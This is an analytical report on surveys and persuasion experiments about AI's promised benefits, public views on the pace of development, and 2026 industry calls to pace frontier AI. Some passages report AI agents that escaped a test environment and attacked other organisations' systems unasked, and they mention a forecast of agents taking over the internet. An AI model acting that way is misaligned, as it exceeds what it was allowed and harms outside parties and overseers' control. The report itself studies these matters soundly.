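Americans are fairly gloomy about AI by international standards. The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey in 32 countries. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that about as many people said AI made them excited as said it made them nervous, and many said both. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to think AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 percent were more concerned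 than excited about AI in daily life and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

The regional difference fits what happened at the AI summits, where countries outside Europe and North America had more reason to want AI's opportunities on the agenda. But it doesn't show that their citizens want faster frontier development, because Ipsos asked mainly about products and services that use AI. Someone in Jakarta may be excited about a translation app without caring when the next model is released. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are richer and more urban than average.

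The American public and the people who build AI differ even more in their expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, compared the company's staff with US adults. Ninety-one percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

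A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports a survey of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August. It adds that, in an economic model, the answers of the median member of the public implied growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and those of the median employee implied 17.1 percent. Even 5.4 percent would be extraordinary for the United States, so the public evidently doesn't think AI is all hype.

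Having high expectations of AI does not always make people want it developed faster. Employees of AI companies have some of the highest expectations, yet nearly 1,400 of them signed the call for pacing tools. The signers are self-selected, and some of their colleagues surely disagree. Sacher and colleagues found that, in both of their groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. This may help explain the public's caution, since convincing people that AI will be very capable may make them more worried about jobs as well as more hopeful about discoveries.

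### Why hopes for medicine don't become support for speed

Polls suggest that old people are in less of a hurry for AI than young people, although Bostrom's reasoning implies that they should be in more of a hurry. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 63 percent of people aged 65 and over expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43 percent of those under 30. But when YouGov asked about AI's pace, only 18 percent of people aged 45 and over thought it was about right, compared with 28 percent of younger adults, and almost nobody thought it was too slow.

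Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to expect medical benefits, at 57 percent each. Yet 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and AP-NORC found a gap of similar size on pace. Different expectations about medicine therefore don't explain the partisan gaps. These comparisons are between groups, not individuals, so they could miss some people whose views on regulation or pace depend on the medical benefits they expect, but there can't be many such people who want AI to develop faster than it does now.

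General optimism about AI matters more. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83 percent of people who thought AI's overall effect would be very negative wanted more regulation. Among those who thought it would be very positive, 43 percent wanted more and 53 percent thought the current amount was about right. The very positive group was only about 7 percent of the sample, so its figures are rough. Still, many of the people most optimistic about AI apparently see no conflict between enjoying its benefits and regulating it more.

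The simplest explanation is that people weigh medicine against many other effects they expect from AI. Someone who expects better drugs, fewer jobs and less privacy may reasonably want AI to slow down. They may also assume that the drugs will come anyway. The cost-of-delay argument can persuade only people who believe that slower frontier development would delay cures. It is unclear how many do, because pollsters have mostly asked about benefits and pace in separate questions.

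A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey comes closest to testing the argument itself. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether AI's potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. About 36 percent agreed, 34 percent disagreed and 31 percent took neither side. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research funded the work.

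A third of Americans accept that promised benefits can create a duty to build AI. But the question was whether to create AI at all, and someone could answer yes and still want it done slowly. Respondents had also just read a description of AI that gave self-driving cars, photo apps and film recommendations as examples, and hardly anybody proposes to stop those.

### Trust, and who will gain

People may also believe in a benefit but doubt that the companies will deliver it fairly. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 15 percent of the people in Anthropic's large survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted governments or international bodies. Independent experts were trusted most, by 43 percent. The result is more credible than a flattering one would have been, because Anthropic published it about its own industry.

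Distrust of AI companies would explain why people who like AI's benefits also want outside checks. It less clearly explains their views on pace, because the published figures don't show whether the people who distrust the companies are the ones who want AI slowed. Many Americans don't trust the political parties with AI either. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle it better, the most common answer, at 39 percent, was that neither could be trusted to do a good job.

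Many people also expect AI's gains to go to others. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that YouGov's data for The Economist show high earners and technology giants set to benefit while low-paid workers are at risk. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 51 percent of Americans said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7 percent said it would narrow it.

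Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* has the most direct question on whether the public believes promises of AI's benefits. In March 2026 the firm asked 2,716 people how far they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone. Thirty-six percent trusted the statement and 56 percent didn't. Only 26 percent trusted the promise that AI won't cause widespread job losses, and 67 percent distrusted it. Because the first statement promised benefits for everyone, some who distrusted it may still think that AI will benefit most people. The question also grouped government and technology leaders together, so the results don't show which of them people doubt.

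### The dispute over Blue Rose's poll

Blue Rose does research for Democrats, and its report ends with a test of which videos about AI win them the most support. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), dismissed the whole report as a campaign tool. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, so both organizations have an interest in the result.

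ITIF's best example is a question about what the government should put first. People could choose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, or incentives for those companies to keep America ahead, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Help for workers was chosen by 58 percent and the incentives by 20 percent. ITIF calls this a false choice, and the wording supports that. Because the second option mentions eliminating American jobs while the first mentions only limits on profits, someone who cares a great deal about innovation might still choose the first. A fairer question would have offered a choice between help for workers and something else workers want, such as cheaper goods or faster medical progress.

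ITIF is also right to object to one video's script, which says AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. But Blue Rose was testing the script as campaign material, and it did not affect answers to the ordinary poll questions.

The complaint about priming is weaker. ITIF says that Blue Rose used emotional language about a rigged economy before measuring people's views. The slides about a rigged economy do come first in the report, but the answers on them come from a survey in December 2025, and the questions about AI come from other surveys in January and March. Nothing in the slides indicates that the people answering the AI questions had first seen the language about a rigged economy.

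ITIF then accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced finding, that 44 percent of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent pessimistic. But those figures appear on the same slide as the alarming finding that ITIF says Blue Rose preferred, that 69 percent think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. The slide's title also begins with the point that Americans aren't wholly against AI. ITIF was as selective as Blue Rose, because it left out the slide's third result, that only 18 percent were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39 percent pessimistic.

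Blue Rose's question about pace is plainly worded, with the options "too fast," "the right pace," "too slowly" and "not sure." Fifty-seven percent said too fast and 2 percent said too slowly. That majority is smaller than the ones AP-NORC and Pew found, so Blue Rose's politics don't seem to have inflated it. The questions on pace and trust are usable, but the one on workers and profits is a poor guide to what people would give up.

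Groups that want AI regulated also write poll questions that favour their position. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81 percent of voters in closely contested House districts favoured regulatory guardrails on AI and 8 percent favoured no regulation. The institute campaigns for oversight and ran the poll itself. Few people want any powerful industry to have no rules, so the result shows little about how strict voters want the rules to be.

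### The fear of becoming unnecessary

Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, thinks that promises of cures don't address the public's fear that machines will make human beings unnecessary. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026), she observes that technology leaders who disagree about much else have settled on curing cancer as their best argument. She considers curing disease a noble aim, but thinks a longer life doesn't make up for having no part to play in it. Work gives people status, belonging and some control over their lives as well as an income, so losing it would mean losing a social role.

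As evidence, she cites Anthropic's finding that 64 percent of Americans worry about AI-induced job loss, and a Blue Rose question on what the government should do for people whose jobs AI takes. Fifty-four percent wanted it to make sure there were new, good-paying jobs, and only 17 percent wanted it to give people money directly. These answers support her less than she suggests, because the money was to cover basic needs. A good job pays more than that, so someone who cared only about income would also choose the job. A better question would offer the same income with and without work.

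Other results fit her view somewhat better. The second most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 56 percent, was cognitive dependency, a fear about people's abilities rather than their pay. Eom and colleagues found that 64 percent expected AI to make it too difficult to tell what is human and what isn't. But most people don't expect to lose their own place soon. Quinnipiac University found that 70 percent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Many may be worried about their children or about society in general.

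Teslo's account of the opposition to data centres is the hardest part to test. She suspects that complaints about water, electricity and noise are respectable ways of expressing a deeper fear. Quinnipiac asked opponents about those three reasons, and 72 percent cited electricity costs. But it didn't offer a reason to do with human purpose, so the answers can't show whether she is wrong. Electricity bills are a real expense, and a company that kept them down might find out how much opposition remained.

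If Teslo is right, better evidence of medical progress won't win much support for speeding up AI, because it doesn't address what people fear they would lose. Companies would do better to show that people will still have a say and something useful to do. If the main obstacle is instead doubt about who gains, cheap access to the new drugs might help more. Polls taken at a single moment can't show which approach would work, though experiments can help.

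## Whether benefit messages change people's views

Researchers have run experiments on messages about AI, but most of these, unlike the imagined Alzheimer's drug experiment, give each group different facts. They can therefore show that a message persuades people, but not whether its facts or its emphasis persuaded them.

Researchers also differ in what they ask people after showing them a message about AI's benefits. Most ask whether people trust AI, want it used more widely or want it regulated. A message can succeed by these measures without making anyone want faster frontier development.

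### One sentence about progress or danger

In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). One group read only the definition. A second group also read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third group instead read a sentence saying that AI brought many dangers and could end humanity, and a fourth read both sentences. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the strongest support for AI.

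Average support was 2.50 among people who read only the definition, 2.59 among those who also read the hopeful sentence, and 2.41 among those who also read the warning. The gap between the hopeful and warning groups was larger than chance would easily explain, but neither differed reliably from the definition-only group. So the experiment doesn't show that adding a promise of benefits raised support.

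Pictures made some difference when combined with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence beside images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning beside images of film villains such as the Terminator. Even this gap was only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4.

One vague sentence is a weak message. Bingaman and colleagues thought that longer texts or more specific benefits might have a larger effect, and later experiments used both.

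### Shorter waiting lists and miraculous cures

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK* (2026) describes a trial that tested five arguments for AI on 2,004 British adults. Teneo advises companies on winning over the public and politicians, so it had a commercial interest in finding an argument that works. But it published the full texts of the arguments and the figures behind its main result, so readers can check that result.

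Teneo randomly divided people into six groups of about 330. One group read nothing, and each of the others read one argument of 126 to 144 words. Teneo then asked everyone whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the argument had no effect.

| Argument | Support wider use of AI | Change in points | p-value |
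|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | | |
| Britain will be a global success | 47.8% | +2.6 | 0.51 |
| People will be better off | 45.5% | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| Public services will improve | 55.6% | +10.4 | 0.008 |
| Everyday life will be easier | 52.0% | +6.8 | 0.08 |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45.3% | +0.1 | 0.98 |

Testing five arguments gives five chances of finding an effect by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a strict way to account for this, multiplies each p-value by five. The corrected p-value for the public services argument is 0.039, still below the usual limit of 0.05. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the figures are compatible with a true value from about 3 to 18 points.

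Teneo's figures do not justify its conclusion that only one argument really changed minds. Support after the everyday-life argument was 3.6 points lower than after the public-services argument, a gap that chance could easily produce. The groups were also too small for Teneo to detect most real effects of four or five points. But the two economic arguments, which most resemble what governments promised at the AI summits, clearly did less well than the public-services argument.

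The public-services message was mostly about the National Health Service. It promised faster diagnosis, better management of waiting lists and less paperwork for staff, and also mentioned new treatments for cancer and dementia. Teneo asked the 186 people who liked the message why. Shorter waiting times came up in 27 percent of the answers, less administrative work in 24 percent and medical research in 13 percent, perhaps partly because the message said less about research. Although curing disease is Americans' most common hope for AI, it evidently wasn't what most of these people noticed. A person may hope AI will cure dementia without seeing that as a reason to change their mind about AI, perhaps because a shorter wait for a scan seems more likely.

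Teneo asked 502 British technology professionals which of the five arguments would persuade the public best, and 21 percent picked public services, about the share expected from random guessing. Teneo also asked 102 members of Parliament which of six ways AI could help society would be the argument most likely to persuade MPs, and 64 percent chose faster NHS diagnosis and new treatments. This is evidence of what MPs expect to persuade their colleagues, but Teneo didn't test whether the argument changed any MP's position.

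American focus groups reacted badly to grand promises about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups in July and August, held separately with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious tested a script in favour of safety rules against a "techno-optimistic" one. Participants didn't believe many of the optimistic script's promises of rapid improvements in health, lifespan, food production and the economy, which Engagious calls "miraculous claims". They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

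The safety script did much better with all four kinds of participant. It began with familiar worries, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to larger dangers and ended with specific rules. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found the larger dangers far more believable.

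Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. It was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, and it describes the optimistic script as the opposition's. A company with a large advertising budget might have written a more persuasive script. Still, the groups suggest that people judge a promise partly by whether it resembles anything they have seen. That would help explain why a real incident worked better than famous people's warnings and why Teneo's modest promise did well.

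### Liking AI more without wanting fewer rules

A benefit message could weaken oversight if it made people less willing to regulate the companies that promise the benefit. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested something close to this with 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

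The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with other policies. The negative text warned that AI could come to use as much electricity as a country such as Sweden or Argentina. A control group read neither. Some versions credited the claims to a scientist and others to a news article, but this made almost no difference. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer from the control group's, on scales from −100 to 100.

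| Subject of the question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Government support for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Own future use of chatbots | −0.6 | −9.3 |

The positive text made people much keener on subsidies but reduced their support for regulation by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The control group's average on regulation was about 42, so people who had read the positive text still clearly favoured stricter rules. The 5-point rise after the negative text isn't very secure either. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of each effect in advance and used a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided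 test, the result would have narrowly missed statistical significance.

Some of the contrast between subsidies and regulation comes from the study's design. The subsidy was for the kind of technology the positive text had just described, while the regulation question was about AI companies in general. A promise about efficient buildings may only make people want efficient buildings. If so, a promise about cancer drugs might lead to more funding for AI in drug research without making voters less willing to have frontier models tested.

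Only the negative text changed people's views of what AI would do to humanity. This might mean bad news about AI affects views on other subjects more easily than good news does, but the two texts weren't matched. As Brodeur and colleagues note, the negative text was about AI in general and named ChatGPT, while the positive one was mostly about buildings. A negative text on a similarly narrow subject, such as the energy used by AI-run thermostats, might not have made anyone more pessimistic about humanity. People who read the positive text did say they were somewhat more likely to pay for a chatbot, even though the text was mostly about something else.

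Support for environmental regulation barely fell when people learned that AI saves energy, even though this gave them a direct reason to worry less about its electricity use. It gives them no such reason to drop a rule against models that could help make a virus, so support for safety rules would probably fall even less, unless the message also claimed that the rules would prevent the savings.

*What the UK public thinks about AI* compares one message about AI's benefits with four about particular rules. It is based on a survey by Diffusion and CPS Insights in December 2025, with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. As people listened to each recorded message, they turned a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found it, then rated it again at the end. The benefits message called for a "pro-innovation" approach that would make Britain a leader in trusted AI. The other four called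 for an independent regulator, protection of artists' copyright, a say for workers, and safeguards against runaway AI.

The innovation message had the highest average rating after ten seconds, at 62.5, but the lowest final rating, at 67.1. The copyright message finished at 75.4 and the regulator message at 72.7. The innovation message also divided people most. Its score rose from 65 on the dial to 75 in the final rating among the people Diffusion calls Market Optimists, and fell from 64 to 61 among those it calls Alarmed Populists. Diffusion attributes this pattern to the message's vagueness. The more successful messages named somebody responsible, a harm and a remedy.

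The summary's claim that hopeful messages of this kind "collapsed on reflection" is too strong. The innovation message averaged 68.7 at the end of the recording and 67.1 afterwards. It did badly mainly because reflection raised the averages of other messages but not its own. It also promised clear rules based on risk, so it wasn't an argument against regulation.

Ratings of persuasiveness can also mislead. In Teneo's trial, 63 percent of the people who read the reassurance about safety found it believable, almost the same share as for the public-services argument, but it had no detectable effect on their support for AI. The dial test had no control group, so it can't show whether any of its five messages changed opinions. People may have scored the copyright message highly because they already agreed with it.

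*What the UK public thinks about AI* contrasts its findings with advice from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, which wants advocates to talk about practical uses such as easier medical appointments. Practical benefits may be the best way to get people to accept more AI in hospitals, as Teneo found, while a named regulator with definite powers may be the best way to win support for a law. The two messages are fairly compatible, and the same person could agree with both.

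### Trust in AI, and a disappearing effect

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, tested something closer to pure emphasis framing, because both versions of their news article reported the same research. They ran two experiments in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. One version stressed progress, and the other stressed harm and unclear responsibility. Each version had three variants, which described the chatbot in plain terms, as warm and human-like, or as precise and machine-like.

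Silva Luna and colleagues report that the progress version increased trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Increases in how useful people found AI and how willing they were to use it did not. But because of how the researchers set up their statistical model, the 0.43 applies only to the article that described the chatbot plainly. Their other coefficients imply that the emphasis on progress made almost no difference to trust when the description was human-like (about 0.03) or machine-like (about −0.05). The researchers suggest that reassuring descriptions matter most to people who have just read about risks.

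In the second experiment, 868 people read an article on AI and labour shortages that again stressed either progress or risk, and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The article's emphasis had no detectable direct effect on how they judged the chatbot. It seemed to have a very small indirect effect, because people who had read about progress were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly more. Using the chatbot probably influenced their judgement more than an article they had read a few minutes earlier.

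Neither experiment included a group that read a neutral article or no article, so nobody can tell whether stressing progress raised trust or stressing risk lowered it. Silva Luna and colleagues had also planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data. That is better than relaxing it afterwards, but many participants may still have answered without much thought.

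Telling people what scientists agree on may work better than stressing progress. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI. As the title indicates, the support was for socially good AI, which few people oppose. It is less clear whether telling people that scientists agree AI helps with, for example, weather forecasting would make them accept a faster race to superintelligence.

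### Racing and pausing

None of the experiments so far asked people how fast AI should advance. Of these, Bingaman and colleagues came closest by asking about developing and banning AI, but someone who supports development may want it to be fast or slow. Two other studies asked about something closer to pace.

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI arms race in an American survey. They first told all respondents that leading analysts believed the United States and China were starting such a race. Some then read a short news article. In one version, a national security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third version gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the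 good of all people.

Everyone then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if America had to give up some of its advantages. Only Musk's warning made a clear difference. It reduced agreement with the military investment by 27 percent, according to Zhang and Dafoe, but didn't clearly raise support for cooperation. The call to stay ahead of China had no detectable effect on either answer.

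Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether the promise of winning makes people want to race, and the promise did not have that effect. But everyone, including the people who read no article, had already read in the introduction that an arms race was beginning, so the official's argument may have added little. The experiment also predates ChatGPT and concerned military spending, so it is weak evidence of how people would react today to the claim that a rival might reach superintelligence first.

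Zhang and Dafoe also found that many people didn't treat the two policies as alternatives. Across the whole sample, agreeing with one was almost unrelated to agreeing with the other. Readers of Musk's warning were more likely to see a conflict between them. A message may therefore change opinion partly by making people notice a trade-off they hadn't considered, and a promise of benefits usually doesn't do that.

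The other study measured support for a pause. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for a master's degree at Oxford. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Three groups each read a different article explaining that danger. One article was frightening, one was hopeful, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as a control. The hopeful article described promising efforts to make AI safer, rather than benefits such as cures or economic growth.

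Johanna then gave everyone a short summary of different opinions about a six-month pause on certain AI development and asked whether they supported it. The frightening article raised support for the pause the most. People who felt more afraid after reading were more likely to support it, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. Hope about safety may therefore make a pause seem less necessary. But she assigned only the articles, so some of the people who felt hopeful may have opposed a pause anyway.

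The pattern was different for regulation, where all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were too small to be reliable. These readers also tended to think regulation would work better, which seems to partly explain their support. A hopeful message could in principle help a campaign for an agency and hurt a campaign for a pause.

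This is weak evidence. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis. A commenter points out that with only one article for each emotion, something else about the texts might explain the results. Because hope here meant hope about safety, the experiment can't show how a promise of cures would affect support for a pause.

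None of these studies has tested the argument that slowing AI down would delay its benefits. Teneo's participants read that AI would help the health service, but not that rules or slower development would put this off. An experiment could test the argument by telling one group that AI may help to cure Alzheimer's, telling a second group the same thing but adding that a two-year pause would delay the cure, and then asking both about the pause. If support fell only in the second group, the claim about delay would explain the drop. An equal fall in both groups would show that mentioning the benefit is enough. Company lobbyists and politicians such as JD Vance do claim that regulation would delay AI's benefits, so their arguments could affect opinion on regulation more than the messages in these experiments did.

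### When people hear both sides

In most of these experiments, each person sees one side of the argument, but the public usually hears several. Bingaman and colleagues had some people read both the hopeful sentence and the warning. Average support in this group was 2.55, between the averages for people who read only one of the sentences and close to the average for people who read neither. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and each sentence had little effect by itself, so the result is weak evidence that opposing messages cancel out, as research on other political subjects would predict.

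A message can also affect views on one question more than on another, so neither side may win overall. Brodeur and colleagues didn't show anyone both of their texts, but their figures allow a rough guess. If the two effects simply added up, a person who read both would view AI's effect on the environment about 9 points less favourably, but would still be about 9 points more favourable to the subsidy. The guess may be wrong, since people who see one text contradict another may distrust both. But it suggests that a campaign could lose the general argument about AI and still win money for a particular use of it.

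Johanna's mixed article is another small piece of evidence. It raised people's sense of danger less than the frightening article did and more than the hopeful one, so adding good news about safety weakened the warning without removing its effect. The order may also matter, but she only tested a mixed article that put the hope last.

In real debates, people also respond to each other's claims. If an opponent of a safety law says it would delay cures, a supporter may answer that clinical trials cause most of the delay. No experiment described here allowed such a reply. Engagious tested both of its scripts, but it wrote the losing one itself.

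### How long the effects last

These experiments recorded people's answers in the same session as the message, often within minutes, so the ten points that Teneo's best argument added might have disappeared a week later. Bingaman and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues both call for research on how long such effects last and what happens when people see the same message repeatedly.

Research on other policies is mixed on whether messages have lasting effects. Fang and Innocenti, in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed videos to some of the 2,688 Americans in their study. Some videos explained how a carbon tax would work if the government returned the money to the public, some corrected mistaken beliefs about how many other people support climate action, and some did both. Support for the tax rose at first, but the increase faded after several months. The combined video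 did have a lasting effect on strong opposition, reducing it by more than 20 percent. Zhang and Dafoe recommended trying longer texts such as newspaper opinion articles, citing research by Alexander Coppock and colleagues that found these had long-lasting effects.

Carbon taxes are an older and more partisan subject than AI. People with less settled views of AI might be easier to persuade, but the next message might change their minds back just as easily. Teneo found that British adults who were undecided about AI tended to be older and poorer than the rest of the population. They may also hear little about AI, in which case the effect of a single message could last longer with them than with people who often see new claims.

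Earlier exposure to these messages makes even the short-term results harder to interpret. By 2026 nearly everyone in a control group had already heard that AI might cure cancer and that it might take their job, so an experiment measures the effect of hearing one more message. A promise that seems to have no effect may have changed people's views years ago, or people may have heard it so often that they have stopped believing it. Both explanations would produce the same questionnaire results, and researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly over several years to tell them apart.

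## How promised benefits are used to argue for slowing down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that began with the hope of a "dramatically better future". They wrote that the world might need a way to gain time if it was to realise AI's potential, because AI that automates AI research could soon advance faster than people can control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

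Two months later, Dario Amodei made a longer argument of the same kind, and the heads of three rival AI companies agreed with him within hours. Until then, most company leaders had cited AI's benefits as a reason not to hold it back. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) summed up the new position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapted from a military saying.

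### What has to be true for the argument to work

Some people who favor slowing down argue that advanced AI could do enormous good for a long time, and that a disaster could prevent most of it. A one-year delay would lose only a year of that good, so they think even a modest reduction in the chance of disaster would justify it.

A simple calculation shows how modest. Suppose AI would benefit people equally in each of the next T years, but has a probability p of first causing a catastrophe that ends everything. Slowing down by d years loses d years of benefit and lowers the risk by Δ. It is worthwhile when

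Δ > (1 − p) × d/(T − d).

The longer AI's benefits would last, the stronger the case for waiting. If 50 years of benefits are at stake and there is a 10 percent risk of losing them, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about 1.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. A five-year delay has to lower it by 10 points, eliminating it. For someone who counts 1,000 years of benefits to future generations, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point is enough to justify a one-year delay.

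As in Bostrom's model, people with little time left have more reason to hurry. For someone who expects to live ten more years, a one-year delay would have to remove the whole 10 percent risk to make up for the lost year. So the claim that people lose little from a short delay is true only on average.

The argument also depends on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe were only 2 percent, eliminating it would not justify a two-year delay over a 50-year horizon. People who think AI is already nearly safe can therefore accept the reasoning and still reject the conclusion.

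Many accidents would set AI back without ending everything, which weakens the argument. Gene therapy had such a setback in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, died in a trial. Regulators halted several trials, investors lost interest, and the FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, though technical problems explain part of that wait. If a comparable accident would set AI back ten years, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 10 percentage points.

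Most of all, people have to use the extra time well. If Δ is zero, no delay is worthwhile. Biologists used a delay well in the 1970s, when they were first combining DNA from different species. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to some of these experiments, and in early 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. In 1978 scientists used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. But the biologists were a small group with a definite task, and no companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for them to finish.

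### Amodei's case for pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* argues for pacing AI development, but it begins with the benefits. Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that they could not have treated fifty years ago. His father is the kind of person the cost-of-delay argument for faster AI is about.

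Amodei concluded instead that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited two developments from the previous few months. First, AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, that summer a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computer systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He called it a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

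Amodei's most specific forecast was that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but that damage alone can't justify slowing AI if his promises about its benefits are also right. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so one extra percentage point of growth is worth over $1 trillion, and Amodei expects AI to add much more than that. His argument for slowing down therefore depends on the larger disasters he thinks would follow as AI grew more powerful, or on a public reaction that blocked AI for years.

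Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought the models had become an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

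This is close to Bostrom's reasoning for supporting brief pauses late in development, and it has the same weakness. Researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models than from this year's, so someone could always use the argument to justify waiting a little longer before slowing down. Amodei has to assume that today's models are already similar enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying, but not yet too dangerous to study.

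He also says that more time would let society deliberate about how to use AI, a reason that already applied in 2023. Legislators could have used a pause then to write laws, and diplomats could have begun talks about inspections. Neither group would have needed a more capable model to experiment on. So he explains why a pause for technical research would have been premature in 2023, but not why a pause for lawmaking and diplomacy would have been.

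The plan has three steps, which companies and governments can take in any order. In the first, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

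Amodei said that a coordinated version of the plan would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead, which makes it seem that companies and governments would lose little from the delay. He did not estimate how many people would die waiting for the cures he had described at the start, although by his own figures the number could be very large.

### Who agreed

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning, New York time, on Saturday, 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven in the evening Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path, though the details needed work.

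Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded xAI the same year. Only two months earlier, Hassabis had proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown. Altman's agreement was perhaps the least expected. He also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027 because it had too much safety work to do, a commitment that cost the company money. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he also said OpenAI's leaders had discussed pausing tests to make the technology safer.

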